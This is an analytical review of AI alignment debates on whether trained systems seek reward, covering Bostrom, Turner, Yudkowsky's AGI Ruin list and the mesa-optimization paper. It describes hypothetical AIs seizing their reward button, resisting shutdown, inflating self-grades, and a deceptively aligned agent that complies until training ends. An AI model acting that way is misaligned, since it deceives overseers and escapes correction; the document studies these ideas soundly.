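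Turner later described networks trained with reward in much the same way. Bostrom treated this as a separate technique, "value accretion", which designers would have to build on purpose. He doubted that they could copy the human version, which evolution had fitted closely to the human brain, and left open whether an artificial substitute would work. He gave no sign of thinking that ordinary reinforcement learning might already be such a substitute.

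### The case for danger without reward

Bostrom's argument for danger comes earlier in the book, in chapters 7 and 8, and rests largely on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with a wide range of final goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. Chapter 7 discusses self-preservation, protection of the agent's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. A superintelligence that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have a use for every computer on Earth and a reason to stop people from switching it off. If it were also too powerful to resist, the result would probably be catastrophic.

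In *Superintelligence*, reward is only one of the goals that a superintelligent machine could have. Chapter 8 describes an AI that seizes its reward signal and then devotes its resources to protecting it, but it also describes AIs with other goals, such as making paperclips. The same argument for danger applies to all of them, so it would be about as strong without the reward-seeking AI.

Chapter 12 does lose part of its argument if trained systems need not want reward. Bostrom argues there that good values are hard to load, and his only objection to loading them by reinforcement learning is wireheading, which would not apply to systems that don't want reward. He could have borrowed another objection from his section on evolution, since a search for high-reward policies can also find something that passes the test without being what the designers wanted. He might then have rated reinforcement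 learning "less promising", as the table rates evolution.

Some early readers nevertheless thought that the whole book was about reward. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky saw intelligent systems as "reward-maximizers" and mistook the dangers of that design for dangers of AI in general. Goertzel, who works on building general AI, made a complaint similar to Turner's nine years earlier, but his example is confused. It describes a reward-maximizer whose goal system rewards it for covering the universe with paperclips. If such a machine's goal is the reward itself, it doesn't need paperclips once it can get the reward signal directly. Bostrom's argument does apply to a machine whose goal is paperclips, even if that machine has never received a reward.

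Other readers repeated Bostrom's claim about reinforcement learning in a simpler form, without his hedges. In *Superintelligence 20*, a summary for an online reading group in early 2015, the reinforcement learner "tries to maximize the reward signal". The summary leaves out "Insofar as", the endnote and the wireheading, and the discussion below it was about other matters. The next week's post, *Superintelligence 21*, contrasts two machines that hear a person say "friendly". A value learner treats the word as a clue to what is valuable, while a reinforcement learner would try to make the person say it as often as possible.

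### Turner's charge

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), Turner quoted the reinforcement learning row of Bostrom's table and called it "nonsense". (He cited page 253, where the table appears in a later edition.) His main reason was that reward acts as a multiplier in the update rule. He added that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward.

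He also thought Bostrom had the practical question backwards. By then, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, had become a standard way to make language models behave as their makers wanted. Turner wrote that GPT-4 as people knew it would not have existed without RLHF.

Turner guessed that the mistake came from a change in how researchers described their work. In his account, control theorists in the 1950s reasonably spoke of minimizing cost, reinforcement learning researchers were writing by the 1990s that the point was to maximize reward, and Bostrom repeated the phrase in 2014. Researchers certainly did write this way. *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* quotes the standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, which defines the field as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal".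 But Bostrom did more than repeat the phrase, because in the endnote he considered Sutton's definition, saw that it did not settle what an agent wants, and set it aside.

Turner mentions neither the endnote nor the words "Insofar as". He also complains that Bostrom spent "a few pages" making the mistake "at great length", which is hard to reconcile with the two paragraphs in chapter 12.

The remark about intentional reward-seeking is hard to assess because so much depends on what "intentionally" means. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models whose reward depended on the grades they gave themselves came to give grades near the maximum, while their accuracy was about 5 per cent. Training had reinforced the inflated grades directly, so the result does not show that the models meant to maximize reward. Turner thought the best argument against his own view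 was that human brains seem to learn by reinforcement, and people often care to some degree about something closely tied to their reward.

Turner estimated that such early errors wasted tens of thousands of hours of researchers' time, including his own time spent proving theorems on the tendency of optimal policies to seek power. His account of his own time is reliable, but the total is a guess. He also blamed the general idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. Bostrom is only partly to blame for that idea, since Dewey had published it in 2011 and Muehlhauser and Helm in 2012.

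### Which algorithms Bostrom meant

In the comments on Turner's essay, one reader defended Bostrom by arguing that he had been writing about reinforcement learning as people historically understood it, in which a network acts in the world by itself and receives a reward that depends on what happens there. In RLHF, people judge the network's outputs. The reader thought one popular version of RLHF was closer to ordinary supervised learning, since a person who picks the better of two answers supplies only about one bit of information. Bostrom also could not have had PPO in mind when he was writing in 2014.

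Another commenter answered that REINFORCE was 22 years older than Bostrom's book, and that reward, or some quantity computed from it, also scales the update in a family of later methods. The commenter added that the core of these algorithms had changed so little in three decades that a recent comparison had found REINFORCE better than PPO for tuning language models.

Bostrom's defender conceded the link between PPO and REINFORCE but argued that Bostrom had a different kind of algorithm in mind, as he had made clear in the text by referring to an evaluation function and a backgammon program.

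Each of them had a point. Bostrom did describe methods that learn values, and Turner's argument from the update rule has much less force against those. In the backgammon program, too, reward acts only by changing numbers, but those numbers are forecasts of reward, and the program chooses the move with the highest forecast. So knowing that reward adjusts a system's parameters does not tell us what criterion the adjusted system uses to choose its actions.

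However, Bostrom wrote only that algorithms "often" build an evaluation function, and he applied his conclusion to most of the methods in use, though his defender implied that he meant only value learners. REINFORCE is therefore a legitimate counterexample to the general statement, and Bostrom could have found it in the literature.

The defender also cited DreamerV3, a recent system that learns a model of its surroundings, as a step back towards agents that actually maximize something. This example is less clear than it looks, because DreamerV3 uses its model to generate imagined experience, on which it trains its policy with a form of REINFORCE. When it acts, the policy responds to the situation without searching through plans.

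### Optimized for reward or optimal for it

A commenter who had been at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, from 2017 to 2021 disagreed that people had never come across the multiplier account. Most of the doctoral students there had written reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch, and anyone who does so soon sees that reward acts as a weight. In the commenter's view, people instead confuse what a policy was optimized by with what it is optimizing for, and they assume that an optimized policy is optimal. The commenter thought Bostrom had made the second mistake. A wireheading agent does collect more reward than an honest one, but training won't necessarily produce the wireheading agent.

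This diagnosis does not quite fit what Bostrom wrote. He argued that the agent wants reward and, once it understands enough, will see a better way to get it. An agent could reason like that while being far from optimal, and Bostrom did not argue that training finds the best possible policy and that this policy wireheads. In the line of his table about creating a system that seeks reward, he seems instead to confuse what training selects for with what the trained system bases its choices on. If his argument assumes optimality at all, it does so in the phrase "increasingly accurate estimates". That assumption is safe for positions that the program often meets but doubtful for levers that it has never pulled.

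The same commenter recalled the reasons people gave, around 2017 and 2018, for thinking about optimal agents anyway. Researchers at MIRI said that anyone who couldn't reason about ideal agents would be badly confused, so that problem should come first. Others expected powerful future systems to resemble an ideal agent more than they resembled the weak systems of the day, though the commenter thought this had become harder to maintain since GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s, including the Go program AlphaGo, contained a part that looked for actions with the highest learned score, so it was understandable to expect later systems to work that way too. The commenter accepted that this expectation had turned out wrong for the leading language models, nearly all of which use policy gradients.

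These are decent reasons for the research, and they make the old expectation easier to forgive. But Bostrom gave none of them in his two paragraphs, and AlphaGo came after his book.

One commenter replied that people can explain an algorithm without having absorbed it, like an economist who understands expected value but still buys a lottery ticket every week. That may be true, but it makes the charge of confusion very hard to answer, because only agreeing with Turner would prove that someone had absorbed the point. Another commenter raised nearly the same objection, asking how to tell someone who is confused about a subject from someone who disagrees about it.

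### What follows if the machine does not want reward

In the harshest reply, a critic called Turner's essay "deeply confused" and dismissed the example of RLHF as irrelevant. The critic had always expected reward to be useful while systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe. That is a fair reading of Bostrom, who predicted wireheading "when the system becomes more intelligent". His prediction was about machines far more capable than GPT-4, so GPT-4's good behaviour could not refute it.

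The success of RLHF counts against "unpromising" as advice to researchers, because anyone who took that advice would have passed over a very useful method. If Turner is right that RLHF produces models that do not seek reward, then RLHF is one of the methods Bostrom exempted in his endnote. In that case, its success contradicts his belief that such methods were uncommon, but not his claim about agents that do want reward.

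The same critic argued that even if Turner were right, and imperfect training produced an agent that wanted something other than reward, people would still need a reason to expect that other thing to be good. The critic wrote that if a rocket aimed at the Moon has a faulty navigation system, nobody should expect it to reach Mars instead.

Another participant replied that two errors might cancel out in the case of wireheading. During training, an agent may never stumble on a way to seize its reward. Later, once it understands that such a way exists, it may avoid using it to keep its existing goals, and so never learn to want the reward. The critic answered that this would rule out one very specific bad outcome but do nothing to bring about the specific good outcome that people want.

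The critic's answer fails as a defence of Bostrom's prediction, because an agent that never wireheads is a counterexample whatever else it does. It works much better as a defence of his larger argument, which never required the machine to want reward in particular. Still, a goal other than reward need not be disastrous. Much depends on how precisely training can shape what a system comes to want. Bostrom had raised a version of that question himself when discussing value accretion, and concluded that it needed more research.

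## Yudkowsky's writings from the early essays to the 2025 book

Goertzel accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of seeing every intelligent system as a reward-maximizer. But Yudkowsky had called that view a fallacy in a near-book-length work of 2001. Much later, however, he also wrote about machines that would kill everyone to keep control of a reward button. Whether he contradicted himself depends on which machine he was describing each time and how he thought it had acquired its goals.

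### A fallacy about pleasure

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed a design for an AI that would stay benevolent while it improved itself. The AI's top-level goals are "supergoals", such as being friendly to people. It values all other goals, called subgoals, only as far as it expects them to serve a supergoal. The programmers supply the supergoals, and the AI treats what they tell it as evidence about what its goals should be, so it can correct their mistakes later.

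People often told Yudkowsky that any superintelligence would maximize its own pleasure and minimize its own pain. He began his answer by describing pain, in its most basic form, as feedback inside a mind that makes mental events with bad consequences less likely to recur. Turner described reward in much the same way 21 years later, using different vocabulary.

Yudkowsky thought an AI could have the benefits of such feedback without the feelings. An AI that slipped on a banana peel while crossing a room could work out which of its habits had distracted it and weaken them, and strengthen the ones that had suggested looking at the floor. It would make these changes because it wanted to cross the room, not because it felt pleasure.

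A subtler version of the objection holds that pain and pleasure are part of any goal system by definition, and that "any indicator of success is the de facto supergoal of the system". Yudkowsky called this the "wirehead fallacy" and gave two main arguments against it. One was a regress that starts with a mind that confuses success with its counter of successes, and so uses up whole solar systems to store a bigger number. Yudkowsky asked why such a mind wouldn't also confuse the counter with its *belief* about the counter, in which case it would only have to think that the number was big.

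His other argument was that an AI judges possible futures by the goals it has now. So if it foresees a breakdown in which it will feel enormous pleasure but achieve nothing, it avoids the breakdown. Tomasik made the same argument in 2014.

The regress is the weaker of these arguments, because a designer can stop it anywhere. AIXI's formula refers to the reward input and nothing beyond it, so AIXI has no reason to prefer believing it has been rewarded to actually being rewarded. The argument from present goals is sound for an agent whose goals concern the world, but it fails for one whose goals concern only its own inputs, as Ring and Orseau later showed with the delusion box.

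Yudkowsky also worked through an example of how such an AI would learn from failure. An AI wants to cause a loud noise. It has watched a thunderstorm through a camera and a microphone, and it is 80 per cent sure that flashes of light cause noise. If they do, a flash works 95 per cent of the time. With a value of 100 for noise, flashing its monitor is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, and costs 1. The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. The probability that flashes cause noise then falls to

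(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) = 1/6

or about 17 per cent. A second silence brings it down to about 1 per cent, and another flash is no longer worth the cost.

The failures have changed only the AI's beliefs, though from outside it behaves like a reinforcement learner that has stopped doing something unrewarding. It wants noise as much as before, because this kind of learning doesn't change its goals. REINFORCE instead changes the tendency to act, and doesn't need the system to have any beliefs or goals.

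He knew of a real program that had exploited its own scoring. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983, invented rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule soon reached nearly the highest possible rating, 999, and Lenat's team could not see why. They eventually found that whenever a conjecture earned a high rating, the rule added its own name to the list of that conjecture's discoverers. Lenat finally had to put part of the code where the rules could not modify it.

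The system kept that rule because it happened to attract credit, though the rule didn't want credit in any ordinary sense. This is a very simple form of the process behind the selection argument. Yudkowsky instead attributed Eurisko's trouble to its low intelligence and expected a moderately mature AI to recognize such changes as bad. Bostrom later expected nearly the reverse, that wireheading would begin "when the system becomes more intelligent". They differed because Yudkowsky had in mind an AI with goals about the world from the beginning, while Bostrom had in mind one with only reward.

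So in 2001 Yudkowsky denied that minds pursue their success signals by definition. But he was discussing an AI with goals that people had written in, so the denial does not tell us what he expected from a network that gets its goals from training. He also later disowned the document. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he no longer espoused its ideas and that it was a legitimate example of what not to do. He did not mention the wirehead fallacy in the email, so it is not evidence that he had changed his mind about it.

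### Taste buds and screwdrivers

The 2001 document mostly uses evolution to explain why people are selfish and why an AI need not be. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that evolution did not give people the goal of spreading their genes. Humans evolved a taste for sugar and fat when both were scarce, and they still have it now that both are cheap and too much of them is harmful. Nobody whose deliberate goal was to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky took his title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that organisms are better thought of as carrying out their adaptations than as maximizing their fitness.

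Yudkowsky compared organisms to tools. A person designs a screwdriver to turn screws, but that purpose is in the designer's mind, not in the screwdriver. The screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a different screw, and a toaster will not redesign itself to fit a whole loaf. Similarly, natural selection produced taste buds, but they do not contain the aim of leaving more descendants.

Yudkowsky described a taste bud in passing as "a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry", which makes the organism want foods similar to the one it has just eaten. Natural selection built the circuitry over many generations, and the circuitry shapes desires within a single life. On this account, the reinforcement creates a desire for food, and he did not write that it creates a desire for reinforcement.

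Turner said much the same about reward in a 2022 essay that links to this one. But Yudkowsky's remark is only a sentence or two about animals, in an essay that does not discuss AI, and his argument does not depend on it. If people did crave the reinforcement itself, they would still not be craving genetic fitness, and the slogan would be just as true. The remark is therefore a hint of what Yudkowsky thought about reward, but too little to show that he had always held Turner's view.

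Readers disputed the slogan in the comments. One compared it to saying that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, "only" executes instructions and so doesn't maximize the value of its position. This reader argued that maximizing expected fitness is *why* organisms behave as they do, and executing adaptations is *how* they do it. Another answered that Deep Blue calculates the value of its position and chooses moves to raise it, whereas animals do no such calculation about their fitness. A third pointed out that if even someone who commits suicide before having children counts as maximizing expected fitness, the description no longer predicts anything.

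Both replies were right. Fitness explains how an animal came to have its desires, but predicting what the animal will do somewhere new requires knowing the desires themselves.

Applying this lesson to AI also requires assuming that training works more like natural selection than like a programmer writing down a goal. Yudkowsky relied on that assumption openly in 2022, but in 2008 he was writing about a different kind of machine.

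### Hibbard's smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make superintelligent machines love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then "hard-wire" what those machines had learned into more complex ones as their innate values. In a book chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recognizers would read faces better than people do and would not be fooled by such pictures.

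Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, explained why he was unmoved. He told the parable of the tank-spotting program that Soares later retold, and added that he had never traced its source. In his version, the program passes a test on a hundred photographs it has not seen, because they share the same accidental weather pattern as the training photographs, and fails only when the Pentagon tries it on new ones.

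He then counted the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides those images into members and non-members, and the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the number of images. Each labelled example can rule out at most half of the remaining concepts, so labels alone would single out one concept only after somebody had labelled every possible image. Any real learner has to rely on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some of the concepts that fit the examples over others.

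Suppose a machine is given three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Later it encounters a molecular smiley face. A concept that includes this face fits the original examples as well as one that excludes it. People know at once which concept they meant, but they rely on their own values to tell, and the examples do not contain those values.

In Yudkowsky's account, Hibbard's machine pursues a learned proxy for happiness that engineers have wired in by hand, rather than its reward signal. A machine that pursued its reward signal could set its recognizer's output to the maximum and would have no reason to fill the galaxy with faces.

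Yudkowsky assumed without argument that the machine would adopt the goal its designers had built into the reward, only nine months after explaining that organisms had not adopted the goal of natural selection. Hibbard wrote that the complex machines would have the recognizer as their innate values and also that they would be "positively reinforced when we are happy". Yudkowsky's prediction follows if such a machine plans ahead and scores its plans with the recognizer, because it will then want whatever the recognizer counts as happiness. But a network that only receives the recognizer's output as reward could end up wanting something else that went along with smiles in training, such as the company of its programmers. In Yudkowsky's defence, Hibbard had spoken of hard-wiring, and had also proposed a planner that would predict future human happiness and use the predictions as its values.

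In the 2006 email, Yudkowsky said he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example of a similar problem, but introducing it would have taken too much space. He also described the problem as general to "supervised learning and reinforcement". He evidently saw a machine that seizes its reward and a machine that makes smiley faces as closely related problems. In both cases, a powerful enough machine could get plenty of what its designers had specified without doing what they wanted.

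In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. Hibbard saw reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and he named Hutter among the respected researchers who used it. Hibbard, who thought the danger exaggerated, therefore came closest in this exchange to equating reward with motive.

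The molecular smiley faces now look like a weak example. When a later commenter on the 2008 essay put the case to a language model, it correctly identified that they were not what Hibbard meant. But Yudkowsky had a second argument, which applied even to a machine with a perfect concept of a smile. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, and it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. This argument concerns what the machine values, and a machine can understand what people meant without caring about it.

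Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short form of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, made the general case against simple designs to an academic audience, and Hibbard's proposal was again one of its examples. Yudkowsky held that the problem was solvable, but not simply, and that a wise strategy would involve detailed learning from human values. The danger he described comes from giving a powerful machine a goal that leaves out most of what people care about. This argument applies whether engineers type the goal in or a recognizer learns it, and it does not require the machine to want reward.

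### The list of June 2022

By 2022 the leading AI systems were large networks whose goals nobody wrote in by hand. Yudkowsky addressed them in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, which he published the month before Turner's essay on reward. Several items discuss how training affects a system's goals. Some refer to a "loss", a score that training is meant to lower, just as reinforcement learning is meant to raise reward.

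| Item | Claim | Does the AI want its reward or loss? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Training hard on an exact loss does not produce a mind that pursues that loss | No |
| 17 | Nobody knows how to put a chosen property inside a network, or how to check that it is there | Left open |
| 18 | High reward is not reliable evidence of good behaviour, because an AI can also get it by deceiving or replacing the people who give it | Yes, for the sake of argument |
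| 19 | Current methods offer no known way to aim an AI at things in the world, as opposed to its inputs and reward | Yes, if the methods work as they do on paper |
| 20 | Human raters make predictable errors, and an AI that perfectly maximized their ratings would kill them | Yes, for the sake of argument |
| 21 | Reality corrects an AI's false beliefs, but not a goal that merely fits the training cases | Not necessarily |

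Item 16 is the plainest statement of the point in any of these works. Yudkowsky wrote that optimizing a system even for a very exact and simple loss "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction". His evidence was that humans do not explicitly pursue genetic fitness. He thought there were deep theoretical reasons to expect this to happen again, and that this alone ruled out whole categories of naive proposals for making AI safe.

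Although item 16 is about loss functions, Yudkowsky probably did not mean to make an exception for rewards in reinforcement learning. In item 18 he used "loss function" and "reward signal" for the same thing, and he introduced the AI that wants reward with the words "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal". He was describing an outcome that he had just said training would not produce.

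Read together, the items form an argument by cases. If training fails to make an AI want what its score measures, nobody can tell what it will want instead. If training succeeds, the AI wants a high score, and the surest way to get one is to take control of whatever produces it. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be lethal in both cases, and he expected the first.

Item 20 comes closest to a forecast that trained systems will seek reward. Suppose a rater gives an honest report 8 out of 10 and a flattering, false one 9. A system that has learned what the rater likes will outscore one that has learned what makes a report good. Yudkowsky observed that the best predictor of human ratings is one that also predicts the raters' mistakes. He did not conclude from this, as a supporter of the selection argument would, that training will favour systems that aim at the rating. He wrote only about what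 would happen if a system perfectly learned and maximized the ratings.

### Turner's case against the list

In January 2023 Turner published disagreements with the list and singled out item 19 as a sign that Yudkowsky did not deeply understand that reward is not the optimization target. He now goes further, describing the list as an example of prominent thinkers forecasting doom from reward optimization, apparently because they assumed that such optimization follows from the definition of reinforcement learning.

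This is wrong as a description of the whole list. In item 16, Yudkowsky denies that training on a score produces a mind that pursues the score, which he could not have written if he thought the opposite was true by definition. Turner had certainly read item 16, because his disagreements begin with it. He disputed Yudkowsky's remark that evolution was the only known case, but not the denial itself.

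Item 19 is better evidence that Yudkowsky expected trained systems to want reward, and a reader who saw only this passage would reasonably conclude that he did. He wrote that as far as current methods work at all, their "on-paper design properties" allow them to align an AI only with functions of its inputs and reward. He then described an AI that kills everyone and has "control of your reward button forever after".

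Turner replied that the theory doesn't favour reward as a target. Nobody knows how to make a trained network care about its inputs or its reward either, he said, so it would be no stranger for the network to care about things in the world. This is a good criticism, and it follows from Yudkowsky's item 17. Yudkowsky had a partial answer in the phrase "on-paper", and in the same passage he described a system's eventual goal as something that "accidentally ends up being inner-optimized over". But he still treated reward as the natural target of training, and a goal in the world as something training would produce only by luck.

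Yudkowsky and Turner disagree more deeply about what a reward function is for. Yudkowsky opened one part of the list by mocking people who think of machine learning as a genie and the loss function as a wish. Turner suspected that Yudkowsky half believed this himself, and quoted Yudkowsky's remark that alignment would be easier if a loss function captured exactly what people want. Turner considers this a category mistake because he sees reward and loss as tools for shaping a system.

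Turner read Yudkowsky correctly on this point. Yudkowsky does talk about losses as better or worse statements of a goal, so he did not hold Turner's second claim, that a reward function is not a statement of goals. Even so, Yudkowsky's remark about an exact loss is defensible. A reward with no errors would at least never reinforce deceiving the raters, which helps even if reward is only a tool. Yudkowsky also added immediately that alignment still wouldn't be *easy* in that case, because optimizing for a score doesn't create a mind that aims for that score. Turner objected mainly to the remark about the loss.

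The list's case for danger does not depend on the reward button. Yudkowsky assumed that his readers already accepted the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Item 23 applies instrumental convergence to an AI that resists being switched off, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead" for almost any kind of coffee. Items 18 to 20 are needed only to answer people who hope to make AI safe by having it pursue human approval.

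### What the evolution analogy can carry

Item 16 rests on an analogy with evolution, and in item 15 Yudkowsky told that history in more detail. Humans still served genetic fitness after they invented farming. The break came later, with a burst of technology, including contraception, that was too fast for natural selection to respond to. He expected a similar break in AI, with a system's abilities carrying over to new situations better than its good behaviour. The reason for expecting this does not depend on evolution, so objections to the analogy may not undermine it. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which training corrects. But a goal that fits all the training cases and differs from the intended one elsewhere never causes an error that training could correct.

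Turner thought Yudkowsky had picked the wrong comparison. Inside each brain, a reward system shapes a person's values through many small updates. This process is much more like AI training than natural selection is, and it has happened billions of times. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on how reward shapes values, raised a similar objection in 2023. He argued that people like ice cream because they ate it and their brains rewarded them for it, and that evolution did not train anybody to want or avoid it. Pope saw this as learning working normally, and concluded that AI developers should avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want.

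These are strong objections to what Yudkowsky inferred about a sudden break. They weaken item 16 much less, because the brain is another example of its main point. Turner himself argued that human values are misaligned with the human reward system, since people end up caring about friends and families more than about reward. If so, both comparisons show a process that selects or reinforces by one measure and produces minds that want other things. The two sides disagree about how predictable those other things are, and so about whether training can produce good ones.

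Yudkowsky's 2007 remark about taste buds shows that he knew about both processes, but he built his later argument on natural selection and in item 16 called it the only known case. That was an overstatement, given his own earlier description of how the brain turns reinforcement into a desire for food.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". They again use the example of the human taste for sweet things, which people now satisfy with sweeteners that supply almost no energy. They conclude that an AI's eventual preferences will be related to its training in ways its makers cannot foresee.

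This continues Yudkowsky's item 16, but it fits less well with Soares's 2015 footnote on reward channels, unless that footnote was only about planning agents.

Neither of them seems to have published a statement that he always held that trained systems need not pursue reward. The closest is a passage late in *AGI Ruin* where Yudkowsky says he worked out the problems on the list without anyone else's prompting, but he gives no dates there and doesn't mention reward. One commenter found this claim hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's own essays about the mistakes of his youth. The same commenter guessed, perhaps correctly, that Yudkowsky had seen the 2019 paper on learned optimization as a respectable version of his older idea of "demons", meaning unwanted optimizers that arise inside a system during training.

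## The 2019 mesa-optimization paper and related statements to 2021

The "demons" in that guess come from *Optimization daemons*, a short article by Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website for explanations of technical ideas. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *mesa optimization* dates the article to "probably" 2016. Yudkowsky wrote that a process which optimizes a system hard enough can turn the system into an optimizer, whose goals may differ from what the process was selecting for. In this sense, humans are daemons of natural selection. His AI example was a very capable machine that heavily optimizes one of its internal parts. The part takes over the machine because its goal is something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory.

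The article does not mention reward or reinforcement learning, and the daemon in its main example arises inside an already advanced machine. Yudkowsky thought that small, simple neural networks would probably never produce a daemon. The article is a precursor of the claim about definitions, but it doesn't state it.

According to the same glossary entry, the computer scientist Wei Dai had raised a similar idea on SL4, an early mailing list about superintelligence. In 2022 Turner also recalled a comment from a few years earlier in which Wei Dai said that reward builds up habits of computation in a network. Turner knew of no other earlier statement of this view, and he gave no link or quotation for the comment. The SL4 thread seems too old to be what he remembered, and an untraced comment is weak evidence either way.

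### Two optimizers and two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the word "daemon", which they thought misleading and too suggestive of human beings. Their 2019 paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training fits this definition because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. They called the training process the *base optimizer* and its selection criterion the *base objective*.

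"Risks from Learned Optimization" took the view that most trained networks of the time did not search. But a network could search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. The paper called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word meant as the opposite of "meta", and called the measure it uses to choose between plans its *mesa-objective*.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" says that in reinforcement learning "the base objective is generally the expected return", meaning the total reward that the system can expect to collect. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training found that did well in the training environment. The paper adds that once training is over, what the network does no longer depends on the base objective. It also warns that "a mesa-optimizer might optimize for something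 other than the specified reward function".

They had an argument for why training might produce searchers at all. Suppose the world contains N kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It can spread them over the N situations by tuning a separate habit for each. Or it can spend some of them, f(x), on building a searcher that brings x bits of its own to every situation it meets. Each situation then gets

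(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and a searcher of strength x takes x² bits. With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, and the searcher hardly helps: each situation gets 102.5 bits instead of 100. With 50 kinds, the best x is 25, and each situation gets 32.5 bits instead of 20. The x² is only an illustration, because Hubinger and colleagues left f open, and they admitted that their model makes many questionable assumptions. Still, the example shows why they associated mesa-optimizers with varied environments. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

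### Doors and red things

Mikulik later retold their maze example, in which doors are red in training and blue afterwards. Reaching a door earns a reward of 1. Two agents have learned to plan, but one wants to reach doors and the other wants to reach red things.

After 1,000 training mazes, each agent has collected a total reward of 1,000. If the baseline in Williams's update rule is the average of recent rewards, reward minus baseline is now 1 − 1 = 0 in every maze, so the update is zero and doesn't push the second agent towards pursuing doors. In 1,000 new mazes with blue doors, the first agent collects another 1,000, while the second goes after red objects and collects nothing.

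A careful designer might have made 10 of the training mazes like the new ones. The red-seeker would then have collected 990, and training could have corrected the 10 failures. But the correction might have been narrow, such as an exception for blue doors, and the agent might still have ignored a green door.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote the general point as a pair of equations, assuming for simplicity that the mesa-optimizer pursues its own objective perfectly:

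θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ stands for the network's parameters, π for a policy, and E for an expected value. In the first equation, training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the second, a network with given parameters follows the policy that scores best on its own objective, the mesa-objective O_mesa. The mesa-objective affects training only through the behaviour it leads to, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

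Giving the agent more information does not always help. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends only on the lamp. An agent could in principle work this out, because the reward arrives only after the delay. But training selects on behavior, and an agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants lamplight will both press the button as often as they can.

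Training may fail to correct a wrong goal, and Hubinger and colleagues thought it might even favor one, because a goal that is easy to act on requires less computation. They imagined a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, this child has to work out that the injury would slightly lower its chances of having children twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can avoid the table leg without that reasoning. Wrong goals can also be simpler than the intended one, and there are more of them. An objective that takes 20 bits to write down has about a million shorter alternatives, and to rule them all out, a designer would need situations in which each one leads to a worse score.

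The resulting goals can be close to the intended one and still cause trouble. A cleaning robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor well, but once it notices the soil in a potted plant, it will vacuum that up too. None of these robots or agents wants reward, which fits Turner's later view.

### Systems that come to understand what training rewards

The paper's longest discussion of a single failure concerns a network that does represent its base objective. Hubinger and colleagues thought that, with enough training in varied enough environments, a network would plausibly have to represent the base objective fully. But it could represent the objective as a fact rather than as a goal. They credited this distinction to Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI.

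| Type of system | What it wants | Why it scores well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-aligned | Something that goes along with the base objective | Its goal and the base objective coincide |
| Internally aligned | The base objective, which training has built into its goals | It pursues the base objective for its own sake |
| Corrigibly aligned | Whatever it believes the base objective to be | It finds out what the base objective is and pursues that |
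| Deceptively aligned | Something else | It expects training to change it if it scores badly |

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates deceptive alignment with a grid of nine squares, where the base objective is to reach corner A but the agent wants to reach corner B. The agent will run five times, and training can alter it only after each of the first two runs. By assumption, if it goes to B during training, training replaces its goal with reaching A. The agent knows all this. If it goes to B in the first run, it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs and B in the rest, it reaches B three times. So an agent that cares about all five runs will follow the base objective perfectly until training ends.

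For this to happen, the agent needs a goal that extends beyond the next update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of being changed will go away. Hubinger and colleagues considered the likelihood of these conditions an open question. The example also makes training much harsher than it is, since one mistake replaces the agent's whole goal. Hubinger and colleagues noted that gradient descent changes the agent only slightly in response to any single mistake.

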